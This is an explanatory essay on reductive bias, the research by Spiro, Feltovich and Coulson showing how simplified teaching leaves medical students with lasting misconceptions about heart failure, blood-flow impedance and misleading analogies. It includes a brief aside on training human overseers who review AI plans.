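# Reductive bias: lasting misconceptions from simplified expert training

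## Teaching simplified models to people who must later judge complex cases

Reductive bias is the tendency to understand complex material as simpler than it is. The psychologist Rand Spiro, at the University of Illinois, and Paul Feltovich and Richard Coulson, at the Southern Illinois University School of Medicine, named it in the 1980s. They had been questioning medical students about difficult parts of biomedical science and kept finding the same misconceptions, even though the students' courses had already covered the correct ideas. Most of the mistakes were oversimplifications. For example, students treated a changing process as a fixed state, or interacting parts as independent. The researchers use "reductive bias" for the general tendency and "a reductive bias" for one particular form of it.

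Nobody can learn a hard subject all at once, so teachers have to start with a simplified version. That version is good enough for the many learners who never go further, but it causes problems for those who later have to decide cases in which the omitted parts matter.

*Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding* (Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson, 1991) describes a medical student reasoning about a patient with severe vomiting and diarrhoea. The student knew that vomiting loses stomach acid, which can leave the blood too alkaline, and that diarrhoea loses bicarbonate, a base, which can leave it too acidic. The student concluded that a person with one of these complaints would do better to have both, "because you keep your pH balance in the middle". This reasoning treats acid and base as cancelling out and ignores the body's regulation of fluid. A patient losing fluid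 in both ways is very probably dehydrated already.

Nobody can tell from one transcript how much of that mistake came from earlier teaching and how much from the student's own preference for simple explanations. Feltovich and colleagues suspect that the two usually work together, with textbooks and lectures encouraging a preference people already have.

### Some terms

A misconception, unlike a slip or a guess, is a stable idea that conflicts with the accepted account and produces predictable errors. The psychologist Michelene Chi describes an example in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (2013). About half the participants in her studies of the circulatory system initially believed that blood picks up oxygen in the heart, travels round the body and returns, in a single loop. In fact there are two loops, one from the heart to the lungs and back, where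 the blood takes up oxygen, and one from the heart to the rest of the body and back. A researcher who suspects that a student holds the single-loop idea can test this by predicting the student's answers to further questions and then asking those questions.

Conceptual change is learning that revises an existing idea rather than only adding facts to it. A student undergoes conceptual change by replacing a one-loop model of blood circulation with a two-loop model, but not by learning that the lower chambers of the heart are called "ventricles". Researchers use the term "entrenchment" when a misconception persists after the learner has encountered the correct account.

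Many simplified models are analogies. In an analogy, a person reasons from something familiar, the base, to understand something new, the target. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss a classroom analogy in which the base is a restaurant kitchen and the target is a living cell. The best-known example is probably water in pipes as a base for electric current.

In an ill-structured domain, each case draws on many interacting concepts, and the combination differs from case to case. Feltovich and colleagues use the example of high blood pressure. One patient's condition may depend on how strongly the vessels resist flow, another's on how far the vessels stretch, on the volume of blood or on hormones, yet all of these patients have the same diagnosis. Classroom physics is much better structured, since an expert can sort most of its problems under a handful of principles.

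A domain can be complex without being ill-structured. Spiro, Vispoel and colleagues (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, give the example of the façade of the Old Executive Office Building beside the White House, which is highly complex but perfectly regular, so anyone who understands the pattern understands the whole. An ill-structured domain has no such pattern. Typical examples are often misleading, and the same feature can mean different things in different settings.

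### Three stages of learning

*Cognitive Flexibility Theory* (Spiro, Coulson and colleagues, 1988) gives an account of how people learn complex material well enough to apply it to new cases. It divides learning into three stages. The introductory stage aims for exposure and a general sense of the field, and tests require students to recognise or recall what they have read. The last stage is expertise, which comes after long practice. The middle stage is "advanced knowledge acquisition", when students have to "get it right": they must understand the material, reason with it and apply it in circumstances that their teachers did not rehearse. The paper uses medical school as its model of this stage, because medical students arrive with some biology and are far from expert, but will soon have patients.

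Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) write in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, a companion paper on analogies, that "what helps at the introductory stage may hurt at the advanced stage". Introductory teachers divide a subject into chapters, but a real case draws on several chapters at once. They choose clear examples and leave the exceptions for later, but real cases are full of exceptions. They also reward students for reproducing material as it was taught, which helps little with a case that nobody has described before.

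On this view, simplified teaching can do harm in two ways. A simple idea may get in the way of the fuller idea that should replace it. A student who has done well under introductory teaching may also have formed the habit of expecting topics to divide neatly into separate parts and one good example to represent its whole class. The second harm is more worrying, because a teacher can correct a student's idea of acid and base without changing the habit that produced it, and the student will bring that habit to the next topic.

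Spiro and colleagues accept that teachers can and should present well-structured material simply, that some learners will never need the complications, and that complexity introduced too early may only confuse. They want it introduced as soon as learners are ready. Their warning about simplified teaching therefore applies to people who will go on to make decisions in ill-structured domains.

It is harder than it looks to show that simplified teaching causes lasting misconceptions. A researcher might find a misconception in most students who began with a simple model, but students who began some other way might hold it too, because the subject is hard or because everyday experience suggests it. Feltovich and colleagues cautiously write that the misconceptions seem "at least partially traceable" to introductory methods.

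### Ignorance, false belief and knowledge that stays idle

A person who misjudges a case may never have learned the relevant fact, may believe something false, or may know the right thing but fail to apply it, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

Chi's *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008) distinguishes missing knowledge from knowledge that conflicts with the correct idea. A student who does not know that the heart has four chambers lacks a fact, which a teacher can supply. A student who believes that the heart puts oxygen into the blood has a conflicting idea, and supplying facts may not change it. A later chapter by Chi shows why, using students who believe that blood circulates in a single loop. They read that the right side of the heart sends blood to the lungs and the left side sends it everywhere else. This should conflict with their model, but many see no conflict because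 they assume that blood delivers oxygen to the lungs, as it does to the rest of the body, so they learn the new fact without correcting the model.

Feltovich and colleagues add the remaining fault, which they call inert knowledge, a notion they take from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. A student may be able to define a concept in an examination and still not notice that the patient in front of them is an instance of it. Spiro and colleagues hear the same fault in a common complaint of students, "We weren't taught that", which as a rule means that nobody taught them exactly that. (Feltovich and colleagues also list lost knowledge, which a student once had and has since forgotten. For the person who must decide a case today, it comes to the same thing as ignorance.)

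Simplified teaching could plausibly lead to errors on complex cases in three ways. It leaves gaps, it may suggest something false, and if it presents a concept in only one tidy setting, the learner may not recognise the concept in another (inert knowledge). Only the false belief is a misconception, so a low score on difficult cases is weak evidence that a simplification has caused a lasting misconception. Better evidence would be the same person making the same kind of error across several cases where the simple model predicts it. The remedies also differ, since learners need information to fill gaps and practice on varied cases to overcome inert knowledge. A false belief has to be revised, and the learner may not know they hold it.

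### Leaving something out and suggesting something false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes a related distinction in the philosophy of science, between models that leave properties out and models that deliberately distort. A model that gives only the planets' positions over time leaves out all their other properties. A model of motion on an ice rink that treats the ice as frictionless is a distortion, because real ice has a little friction. Some philosophers hold that leaving properties out, which they call abstraction, never involves saying anything false, because the restricted description is still true as far as it goes. Others, including Nancy Cartwright, allow that an abstraction can be false, for instance when it neglects a factor that makes a causal difference.

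For a teacher, that dispute matters less than what the learner will infer from what is left out. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, study "sins of omission", teaching that is true but misleads because it is incomplete. Suppose a toy has four functions and a teacher demonstrates only one. A learner who assumes that the teacher knows the toy and wants to help will reasonably but wrongly conclude that it has no other functions, because such a teacher would have shown them. Children do reason this way. In experiments that Gweon and Asaba review, young children who had watched a teacher demonstrate one function of a new toy mostly explored only that part of it.

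Their own experiments tested whether children hold such an omission against the teacher. Each child first saw everything a toy could do, then watched a puppet teacher demonstrate one function to another puppet. One toy had only that function, and the other had four. Six- and seven-year-olds gave a lower rating to the teacher who left out three functions, whichever teacher they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had already seen the fully informative teacher, which suggests that they had trouble imagining on their own what a better lesson would have included.

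The small children had seen all four of the toy's functions before the lesson began, so they could tell what it left out. Adult professionals know that courses simplify, but those who have learned only the simplified version may have no idea what it omits.

Spiro and colleagues describe two ways an analogy can mislead. The base may lack properties that the target has, or learners may wrongly carry properties of the base over to the target. Kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two, as Gray and Holyoak remark, so a student who knew cells only through the kitchen analogy would miss cell division. A student might also wrongly infer that cells stop working at night because restaurants do.

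Gray and Holyoak think an imperfect analogy can be valuable in the classroom if the instructor recognises its shortcomings. Spiro and colleagues report misconceptions even where teachers and textbooks had stressed that an analogy was inadequate. Both could be right, since a teacher can know and state a model's limits without the student remembering them when a case comes up.

### The overseer of AI plans

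The problem reappears with overseers, the people who must approve, reject or question what an AI system proposes to do. A plan may have more steps than anyone could read in the time available, or may rely on methods the overseer has never met. An organisation might then teach its overseers to judge plans using a simplified plan model, in which the system gathers information, drafts a change, tests it, and asks permission before doing anything irreversible. This model could be true of nearly every plan, but overseers are needed for the exceptions, such as a plan in which the test is itself irreversible. Studies of medical students can only suggest how well overseers trained this way would do. How far the findings apply depends partly on whether the plans form an ill-structured domain or are regular enough for one general model to cover them.

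There are three views of what happens to a simple model when the learner moves on to harder material. Spiro, Feltovich, Coulson and colleagues hold that early simplifications become misconceptions that persist despite later, correct teaching. The second view is that simple models are useful first steps, which learners extend or replace as they advance. The third is that first ideas persist alongside the correct ones, so a person who has learned both may still answer from the first. A single wrong answer after good teaching fits the first and third views about equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out whether the person also knows the right answer.

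## What medical students got wrong about the heart and circulation

The best-documented misconception in the medical studies concerns heart failure, in which the heart no longer pumps enough blood for the body's needs. Most of the students Spiro and colleagues interviewed in the 1980s said the heart fails because it gets too big and its muscle fibres stretch so far that they can no longer pull properly. According to the researchers, the muscle actually weakens first, for chemical reasons, and the heart enlarges afterwards.

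The students based their explanation on a well-established fact about single muscle fibres, but that fact does not hold for the whole heart.

### From a stretched fibre to a failing heart

A muscle fibre contains long rows of tiny contracting units called sarcomeres. In the middle of each sarcomere are thick filaments of a protein, myosin, with small arms called cross-bridges. Thin filaments of another protein, actin, run inward from the two ends. The cross-bridges grip the actin, pull it towards the middle, let go and grip again further along. The filaments slide over each other without changing length, and the sarcomere shortens.

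How hard a fibre pulls depends partly on overlap, since a cross-bridge with no actin beside it has nothing to attach to. It also depends on activation, which is how many cross-bridges the cell's chemistry switches on. Calcium largely controls activation. A fibre with perfect overlap will still pull weakly if few of its cross-bridges are active.

To study how length affects muscle tension, physiologists fixed a fibre from a frog's hind leg at a certain length, made it contract and hold the contraction, and recorded the greatest tension it produced. They repeated this at other lengths. The resulting length-tension curve rises, levels off and then falls. In the falling part, called the "descending limb", the fibre is so long that many cross-bridges can no longer reach actin.

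Something similar seems to happen in the whole heart. The more blood fills a ventricle (one of the two lower chambers) before a beat, the more forcefully the ventricle contracts and the more blood it pumps out. This is Starling's relation, named after the physiologist Ernest Starling. On a graph, output rises with filling and then levels off, much like the first two parts of the frog curve. Students thought the heart's curve must also have the third part, a descending limb, and that patients with heart failure are on it. One second-year student described the muscle as "falling over the edge".

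Spiro and colleagues separate this reasoning into four beliefs. The first three are that length affects a fibre's force only through overlap, that heart muscle behaves like leg muscle, and that a whole heart behaves like one of its fibres. The fourth, which the students concluded from the other three, is that an enlarged heart is weak because its fibres have stretched past the point of good overlap.

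Heart muscle differs from leg muscle in a way that undermines this. Leg muscle contracts at full activation, but heart muscle only ever twitches at partial activation, so the body can vary the heart muscle's force a great deal without changing its length. In the laboratory, heart muscle tension keeps rising at lengths where leg muscle tension would fall. Heart fibres break or suffer irreparable damage before they reach most of the lengths on the descending limb.

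Fibres in an intact heart would not stretch that far anyway, because a mesh of collagen restrains them and their length increases much less than the heart's volume. Doubling the blood in a spherical ventricle would lengthen the fibres around its wall by only about 26 per cent, since volume grows with the cube of the radius. Starling's relation therefore operates mostly at fibre lengths where the filaments already overlap almost optimally, and the extra force comes from greater activation. When a heart stays overfilled for a long time, it also grows new sarcomeres end to end, which brings each one back towards its normal length, so the sarcomeres in a very large heart need not be much longer than usual.

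In *The "Modern" View of Heart Failure*, a 2008 history of the subject, Katz recalls making a simpler objection in 1965, that a heart cannot maintain a steady state on a descending limb. If more filling reduced output, the blood left in the heart would add to the filling before the next beat, which would reduce output again, and so on until the circulation stopped. Some students described this spiral as the cause of heart failure. But patients can live with heart failure for years, so their hearts must be working somewhere else on the curve.

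According to Spiro and colleagues, the failing muscle does not get energised enough to do its job. They list several likely contributors, including damage to the sarcomeres, faults in the chemistry of activation and changes in the pumps that move ions such as calcium around the cell.

### The interviews

The researchers chose topics by asking colleagues and local doctors, and later medical school teachers across the United States and Canada, which concepts were both important in practice and persistently hard for students. They then interviewed students individually, using a set of questions for each concept. They first asked what analogies or other models the student used to think about the concept. The student then discussed the whole concept freely, before later questions could give anything away. Next came questions about definitions and basic parts, followed by broader ones about combinations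 of ideas and clinical cases, including some that the researchers had picked to expose errors they expected. Throughout, a researcher followed up on what the student had said. Each concept usually took about two hours.

Of 28 students, 18 gave overstretching as all or part of the explanation of heart failure: 7 of the 14 first-years and 11 of the 14 second-years, all of whom had recently finished that year's teaching on the heart. The researchers counted only clear statements of the idea, so they consider the figures conservative. Some established heart specialists gave the same explanation, as did a 1982 cardiology textbook.

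The sample is so small that, even if these students were typical, 18 out of 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a little under half to nearly four fifths. The difference between the two years could easily be due to chance. Teachers had nominated the topics because they were difficult, so the figure is also a poor guide to how common misconceptions are in the rest of the curriculum. Asking students for their analogies at the start may have encouraged some of them to reason by analogy for the next two hours.

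In the interviews, students often discussed activation correctly when asked about it directly, but they did not bring it up when explaining why hearts fail. This is some evidence against the view that an early simplification blocks the correct idea, because these students had learned at least part of that idea. The pattern fits better with inert knowledge, or with a first idea that persists alongside a better one. Spiro and colleagues do not say how many of the 18 could explain activation when asked.

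### How well the accepted account has aged

The students' answer counts as a misconception only if the accepted account is right, and cardiology has advanced since the 1980s. Katz agrees that failing hearts do not work on a descending limb and cites the student interviews as evidence that the fallacy persisted. Katz is not an independent source, having written the textbook the students had been using. But later measurements also support the accepted account, because they found that failing hearts are short of the molecules that supply energy for contraction. So does evidence from the late 1960s that the heart muscle of patients with chronic heart failure contracts less strongly.

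Work on length-dependent activation has also supported the claim that Starling's relation depends largely on activation. Stretching heart muscle makes its filaments more sensitive to calcium, so the same amount of calcium activates more cross-bridges. Physiologists are still studying how stretch does this. The finding makes the researchers' contrast between mechanical and activational causes less sharp, because stretch itself raises activation. Students who thought stretch was important were right about that, but within the heart's working range, stretching strengthens the beat.

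On one point Spiro and colleagues seem to have been too hard on the students. They say that overlap has nothing to do with the low tension of leg muscle at very short lengths, which they put down entirely to a drop in activation. Physiologists usually give mechanical reasons as well. In a very short sarcomere, actin filaments from opposite ends get in each other's way and the myosin runs up against the end walls. The researchers quote a student who said roughly this as an example of a misconception. (The count of 18 is unaffected, as it concerns only the explanation of heart failure.)

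Enlargement is a cause of heart failure as well as an effect. Spiro and colleagues call it "merely a later consequence" of the processes associated with failure. But Katz describes research from 1985 onwards on "remodelling", the progressive enlargement of a damaged heart, which showed that some of the most successful drugs for heart failure work partly by slowing it. A student who said that getting bigger makes a failing heart worse would therefore have been right, though for the wrong reason. The researchers' correction was itself too simple, because it treated enlargement only as an effect.

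Weak contraction followed by enlargement is also a poor description of heart failure in a large group of patients. Doctors measure how well a ventricle empties by its ejection fraction, the share of its blood that it pumps out with each beat. In roughly half of people with heart failure, this share is normal or nearly so. Their hearts tend to be stiff or slow to relax, so they fill properly only at high pressure. Overstretching is an even worse description of their condition, because many of these hearts are not enlarged.

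### Blood flow and household plumbing

The other well-described case concerns whatever opposes the flow of blood around the body, which physiologists call impedance. Teachers often introduce it by comparing blood vessels to household water pipes. The comparison works well for resistance, which depends mainly on how narrow the vessel is. In a rigid pipe with a smooth, steady flow *Q*, the pressure difference *P* needed to keep the fluid moving is

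*P* = *RQ*,

where *R* is the resistance. *R* increases with the viscosity of the fluid (how thick or sticky it is) and increases very steeply as the pipe narrows.

Blood does not flow steadily, because the heart pushes it in pulses. With every beat the heart has to speed up a mass of blood, and this takes additional pressure:

*P* = *RQ* + *L* (d*Q*/d*t*).

Here d*Q*/d*t* is the rate of change of the flow, and *L* depends on the density of the blood and the width of the vessel. In a water pipe with a constant flow, d*Q*/d*t* is zero and the second term disappears, so people don't learn about it from plumbing. Neither equation includes the stretching of blood vessels, which bulge to hold some of the blood from each beat and release it only when they spring back.

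Spiro and colleagues stress that the students knew blood vessels stretch, even though they had learned from pipes. When they had to explain how stretching affects flow, they said that a stretchy vessel can change its width, which changes its resistance. They either ignored density or confused it with viscosity, which also contributes to resistance. In terms of the equations, they treated stretchiness, and density when they considered it, as part of the resistance term, *R*.

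This makes the error hard to detect. A student would correctly answer whether blood vessels are rigid, and would probably get full marks for saying that density and stretch affect the flow. The misconception appears only when someone asks how they affect it. Feltovich and colleagues recommend teaching students to think of impedance as anything that uses up the energy of the heartbeat, not only an obstruction. Accelerating blood and moving it in and out of a bulging vessel take energy even when nothing is in the way.

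The evidence here is weaker than in the heart failure case. Spiro and colleagues say that students "frequently" misunderstood these parts of impedance, even though their courses had usually covered them all, but they give no numbers. The correct answer also needs qualifying. Feltovich and colleagues say that stretchier vessels can sometimes increase the opposition to flow, and found that students could hardly believe this. But in the aorta, the body's largest artery, the familiar danger is too little stretch. Katz names a stiffening aorta as one reason why heart failure with stiff ventricles has become so common in ageing populations. A student who believed that stretchy arteries generally make the heart's work easier would be roughly right about most patients.

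Feltovich and colleagues describe a related error, in which students tended to treat the heart's output as an amount of blood rather than a rate, measured in litres per minute. They reasoned that if the heart puts out more blood, there must be more blood further round the circuit, and so higher pressure in the veins. In fact, pressure in the veins falls because the heart moves blood out of them faster.

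David Kaufman studied the same area separately at McGill University. In *Conceptual Understanding of Complex Biomedical Concepts*, Kaufman (1992) gave people at different levels of training questions and problems about the heart's output and the return of blood through the veins. They ranged from an undergraduate through medical students in each year to qualified doctors and heart specialists. Those with more expertise had more advanced models of the circulation, but Kaufman found significant misconceptions and biases at each level. A fourth-year student, for instance, still misunderstood how the load against which the heart pumps affects the amount it ejects with each beat.

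So the misconceptions the Illinois researchers found extended beyond one class. Kaufman found that understanding improved with training, which is also what one would expect if simple models were useful first steps. But Kaufman compared different people. The specialists may once have held the students' models and outgrown them, or they may have understood the circulation unusually well from the start, which could be part of why they became specialists.

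### Whether simplified teaching caused the errors

These studies don't establish that simplified teaching caused the misconceptions. Spiro and colleagues found errors in students who had learned from simplified lessons and showed that the errors resembled the lessons, but they had no comparison group. Testing the cause would require randomly assigning students to learn either the leg-muscle curve first or heart muscle from the beginning, then questioning both groups months later. Neither Spiro's group nor Kaufman did this.

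An obvious alternative explanation for the students' error about heart failure is that they were taught it. According to Katz, teachers commonly told students for more than sixty years that failing hearts work on the descending limb. Spiro and colleagues had often seen staff at their own medical school teach the overstretching account. Students who gave that account may have learned an outdated theory from a lecturer, without starting from a simplification.

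Yet in their paper on analogies, Spiro and colleagues say that people who liken the whole heart to a single fibre do so "largely on their own". Perhaps some students worked the idea out and others heard it in a lecture, but the two groups could not be told apart from the interviews. The difference matters to a teacher because lecturers who spread the error can be corrected, but if students reach it unaided from a lesson on frog muscle in which every statement was true, the problem is the choice of what to teach first.

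The best evidence that the misconception was entrenched is that the heart failure chapter in the students' main textbook correctly explained the condition through activation and never mentioned overstretching. But the researchers did not interview the students before the course, so it is unknown whether they held the misconception before reading that chapter or picked it up later. Some may not have read it closely. Elsewhere, the same book printed a graph of Starling's relation with a small dip at very high volumes. The text explained that the dip comes from destruction of the muscle and that such volumes do not occur in a living heart, but a student could easily remember the graph without this explanation.

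The blood-flow case is better evidence for an effect of teaching in one respect. Students seem to have come up with the idea that density matters because it makes blood sticky themselves, while fitting a new fact into an old model, since a lecturer is unlikely to have taught it. A model with only resistance in it would predict this particular mistake. But a student who had never heard of the plumbing analogy might also make it, because everyone has used taps and hoses, and people hardly distinguish a dense liquid from a thick one in everyday speech.

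### Whether the errors matter to patients

A wrong idea about sarcomeres can hurt a patient only if a doctor acts on it. Feltovich and colleagues argue that oversimplified ideas carry over into clinical judgement. They cite a student who, while discussing a clinical case, said it was better to have vomiting and diarrhoea together than either alone.

The student's prediction about acidity was partly right, because a patient with both disorders can have a normal blood pH. But the patient still has both disorders, and the normal result might falsely reassure a doctor who reasoned as the student did.

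This was only one remark in an interview, which Feltovich and colleagues quote from an earlier paper by Myers and others. They do not say how many students reasoned this way. On a ward, the same student would very likely have recognised a dehydrated patient and given fluids, because that is the standard treatment.

A general argument supports that guess. Experienced doctors often have a diagnosis in mind within the first few minutes because the patient resembles others they have seen, so they seldom need to work it out from physiology. If most diagnosis works this way, a doctor could misunderstand heart muscle for an entire career without harming anyone. Kaufman describes the role of basic science in clinical medicine as a matter of considerable controversy, and Spiro and colleagues admit that its links with practice can be "subtle and circuitous".

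The treatment of heart failure gives this argument some support. A doctor who blamed overstretching would want to reduce the amount of blood filling the heart, and might well prescribe a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys get rid of salt and water. A doctor with the correct explanation would often prescribe one too, to relieve the patient's fluid retention. Many experts drew the wrong conclusion from the correct explanation. They reasoned that if failing muscle contracts too weakly, drugs that strengthen the contraction should help, and in the short term they do. Katz reports that in clinical trials, long-term treatment with powerful drugs of this type did more harm than good. Beta-blockers, which weaken the contraction, prolonged patients' lives. Doctors learned this from trials, and few would have predicted it from the physiology they knew.

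Spiro and colleagues would reply that deeper understanding is for unusual cases. They have little direct evidence of this. In one of their studies, students who had just finished a course on the heart and circulation took tests of memory, deeper understanding and the ability to apply the concepts to clinical tasks. Scores on the memory tests did not correlate positively with scores on either of the others. This is a good reason to distrust examinations that reward recall, but it doesn't show whether the students who understood more also did better on the clinical tasks.

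Katz retells a more relevant story from the 1930s, when the British physician George Pickering was an intern under one of London's best cardiologists. The cardiologist ordered a blood transfusion for a patient with severe anaemia, which is an ordinary reason to give blood. But this patient also had a narrowed heart valve and bulging neck veins, a sign that blood was already backing up behind the heart and that the patient would be better off with less of it. Pickering thought the order odd but carried it out, and the patient's lungs filled with fluid and the patient died. The cardiologist seems to have made the mistake because of not knowing what the neck veins meant, not because of a misconception left over from a simple lesson. Still, a doctor who had matched this patient to the usual pattern for anaemia would have made the same decision, and Pickering had doubts because he knew how the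 circulation works.

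## Why the simplified ideas formed and resisted correction

The Illinois researchers think that simple ideas are easy to acquire and hard to give up for the same reasons. People like explanations that are easy to think with, and introductory teaching supplies them. A student with such an explanation feels they understand the subject and stops looking for a better one. When they later learn a fuller account, they interpret it in terms of the simple one and keep whatever fits. Spiro and colleagues write that when teachers use analogies to start simple, "the knowledge ultimately acquired often stays simple".

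This implies that the first lesson makes later ones less effective, so a teacher who plans to add the complications next year may find that students resist them. Feltovich and colleagues write that this plan often "backfires". Feltovich still held this view two decades later. *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention* (Hoffman and Feltovich, 2010), written for the US Air Force, includes among its general findings about training that early simplifications can entrench serious misunderstandings, while more difficult initial learning can make knowledge more flexible.

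### The forms of reductive bias

Feltovich and colleagues describe eleven forms of reductive bias and say that they have found others. Most belong to four groups.

Students often treat similar things as though they were the same. They assume that a new example is just like the one in the textbook, or that an analogy which holds in some respects holds in all of them. The students who confused the density of blood with its thickness made this mistake, as did those who assumed that heart muscle and leg muscle are alike in other ways because both have sliding filaments. Spiro and colleagues sum up the second assumption as "a muscle is a muscle". The same habit affects diagnosis, where students tend to attribute high blood pressure to the resistance of the vessels, even in patients whose hormones or blood volume matter more.

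Students also think of continuous processes as fixed, or as a series of steps. Those who mistook a faster flow of blood for a larger amount had replaced a process with a quantity. Others divided the circulation into stages, in which the heart ejects blood, the blood travels, and it returns, and then misjudged how the heart's output relates to its input. The heart cannot keep pumping out more blood than returns to it, because the circulation is a closed loop, but this is easy to miss if one pictures separate stages.

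Students also assumed that one cause, or one way of looking at a problem, was enough. They explained the whole length-tension curve of a muscle fibre in purely mechanical terms and left out activation. A graph of force against both length and activation would be a surface in three dimensions. Textbooks usually print a single curve for one level of activation, and students reasoned as if that curve were the whole relationship.

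In the remaining group, students judge parts in isolation and add them up. A student learns how a fibre behaves on a laboratory bench, assumes it behaves the same way inside a heart, and treats the heart as a large number of fibres. Textbooks encourage this by dividing up the subject. One chapter may explain how a blood vessel's volume changes with pressure, and another how flow changes with pressure. A student has to combine the two, usually without help, to understand what opposes flow in a vessel that bulges with every beat.

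These are good descriptions of what students did, but the categories are loose. Muscle force and heart failure supply examples for five of the eleven forms, so the forms can hardly be separate causes. The categories also include opposite errors, such as treating different things as alike and believing that a general principle applies only in special cases, as when some students thought that only small blood vessels have resistance. If both are simplifications, almost any mistake about a complex subject could be one. The finding that most of the students' misconceptions were oversimplifications is therefore less informative than it sounds, unless someone can predict which way students will go wrong.

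Some of these biases concern particular facts, and others concern how a student pictures a process. The most general are assumptions about the world, such as the belief that a whole is the sum of its parts. Spiro and colleagues looked for such assumptions by asking 60 medical students many questions about the nature of the world and of learning, each with a simple and a complex answer. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. The main group contained 15 questions on very different matters, all contrasting simplicity with complexity. Some students consistently expected the world to be simple and orderly, while others consistently expected it to be complicated.

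This is reasonable evidence that people carry a general outlook from one topic to another, but weaker evidence that simplified teaching produces that outlook. All 60 students had presumably sat through years of introductory science, and some still expected complexity. The researchers also report no comparison between the students' answers and their misconceptions, so it is unclear whether those with the simpler outlook understood medicine any worse.

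### Eight ways an analogy can mislead

Spiro and colleagues developed their account in most detail for analogies. They describe eight ways an analogy can produce a misconception and illustrate each with examples from their interviews and teaching.

| How the analogy misleads | Example |
|---|---|
| A prominent feature of the base has misleading consequences | Water pipes are rigid, so only resistance matters in them. Students know that blood vessels stretch but still think only of resistance. |
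| The base lacks an important feature of the target | Household water pressure is steady. Students forget that the heart must accelerate blood at every beat. |
| Learners add a feature of the base that the target lacks | An overstretched leg-muscle fibre weakens. Students add the same decline to the heart's curve. |
| Learners give the target the base's version of a shared feature | Leg muscle contracts at full activation. Students assume that heart muscle does too. |
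| The analogy matches appearances and leaves out causes | A failing heart looks like a saggy balloon. Students conclude that stretching caused the failure. |
| The analogy is at the wrong level of detail | Joined soap bubbles stand for air sacs in the lungs. The important difference lies inside the bubble's wall. |
| A technical term has a misleading everyday meaning | "Compliance" means stretchiness. Students think of vessels surrendering or obeying orders. |
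| Loose descriptive language has misleading associations | Teachers say that blood "pools" in the veins. Students picture reservoirs outside the main flow. |

The soap bubbles need some explanation. If a tube joins a small bubble to a large one, the small one empties into the large one. Surface tension squeezes the air inside a bubble, and the extra pressure this produces is

*P* = 4*T*/*r*,

where *T* is the surface tension and *r* is the radius. The smaller bubble therefore has the higher pressure. Teachers use this to show what does not happen in the lungs, where small air sacs do not empty into larger ones because the lungs secrete surfactant, a substance that lowers the surface tension. But a student who imagines two bubbles and a tube learns only which bubble shrinks. To see why the lungs are different, the student has to think about the bubble's wall, a film of liquid with an inner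 and an outer surface, and the usual picture is far too coarse to show it.

Students copy the leg muscle's full activation but not the pipes' rigidity, even though the two errors look alike. Spiro and colleagues suggest that learners copy a feature when they have little reason to notice it. When the mismatch is obvious, they correct the feature but keep the conclusions that depended on it.

One analogy can mislead in several ways. Teachers often compare the cross-bridges in a muscle to a rowing crew, which gives a good idea of many small arms pulling on something. But cross-bridges do not pull in unison as rowers do. The comparison also leaves out changes in the muscle's width. And because oars can get tangled, students may suppose that a muscle loses force when its cross-bridges get tangled.

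### Why the wrong idea is easier to hold

Students keep a misleading idea after meeting a better one partly because the misleading idea is often easier to think with, according to Feltovich and colleagues. Their work compares ideas on eight dimensions, each running from simple to difficult. An idea may be concrete or abstract, discrete or continuous, static or dynamic, sequential or simultaneous, separable or interactive, universal or conditional, and linear or nonlinear. It may also be mechanical or organic, depending on whether one can trace an effect to particular parts or only to the system as a whole. A misconception should be easiest to adopt, and hardest to remove, when it lies towards the simple end of these dimensions and the correct idea lies towards the difficult end.

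The overstretching account of heart failure meets this standard well. Filaments pulled too far apart are easy to picture, and there is only one quantity to track. Activation is invisible and involves calcium, several proteins and the pumps that move ions, all working at once and with different effects at different muscle lengths. Some details were also still controversial in the 1980s, and according to the researchers, medical students dislike controversy.

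This part of the theory could answer the complaint that almost any error counts as a simplification, because it predicts the direction of students' errors. Before teaching a topic, researchers could rate the correct idea and its likely rivals on the theory's dimensions, then see whether students come to believe the simpler rival and keep believing it. Feltovich and colleagues offer the dimensions as a guide to which topics need special attention, and the guide would be more convincing if a test like this supported it.

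Spiro and colleagues add difficulties that have less to do with the rival idea. A concept may require a student to keep too many variables in mind at once, or its notation may have little obvious connection to what it stands for. The symbol "2" is close to the idea of two, but "SV" in an equation does little to remind anyone of the amount of blood a heart ejects with each beat.

Intuition also favours some wrong ideas. Feltovich and colleagues use the researcher Andrea diSessa's term "p-prim" for a basic belief about how the world works that a person seldom puts into words. Many physics students, for example, believe that an object keeps moving only while something pushes it. Because friction is everywhere, this belief works well enough for everyday tasks such as sliding a wardrobe across a room, and someone who holds it never fails in a way that would show which assumption was wrong. Everyday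 experience also supported the students who compared a failing heart to a saggy balloon or overstretched putty.

Teachers, textbooks and research can then repeat the simplification. Physiologists first worked out the length-tension curve on a frog's leg muscle, largely because it was big and easy to remove and mount. To get a similar curve for heart muscle, they later used the papillary muscle, which controls the valves. It is straight enough to have a clear length, but it does not pump blood, and it is more like leg muscle than any other muscle in the heart is. They also used drugs to make it hold a contraction, which heart muscle never does in the body. These were sensible ways to make the experiment possible, but students who saw only the resulting curves could not tell how much of the similarity between heart and leg muscle came from the choice of muscle and the drugs.

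Spiro and colleagues call the general pattern a "conspiracy of convenience". Simple material is easier to learn, teach, write textbooks about and test students on. If they are right, though, some students may not really have resisted correction, since they met the error more often than the correct account.

### How errors support one another

Spiro and colleagues' most distinctive claim is that misconceptions come in groups and make each other more believable. Their main example is the comparison between the whole heart and a single muscle fibre, for which they identify eight supports.

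A heart's volume is rather like a fibre's length, and the force of a heartbeat is rather like a fibre's tension. The graphs of the two relationships also have similar shapes, and each of these resemblances makes the other look more significant. Students tend to assume that wholes work like their parts, and they have already learned how filaments slide, so reusing that explanation is convenient. Because heart muscle and leg muscle are both called "muscle", students naturally ignore differences in activation. Once they have left activation out, they have no competing explanation to make them doubt the comparison. The agreement among all these reasons also makes the idea seem more likely to be right.

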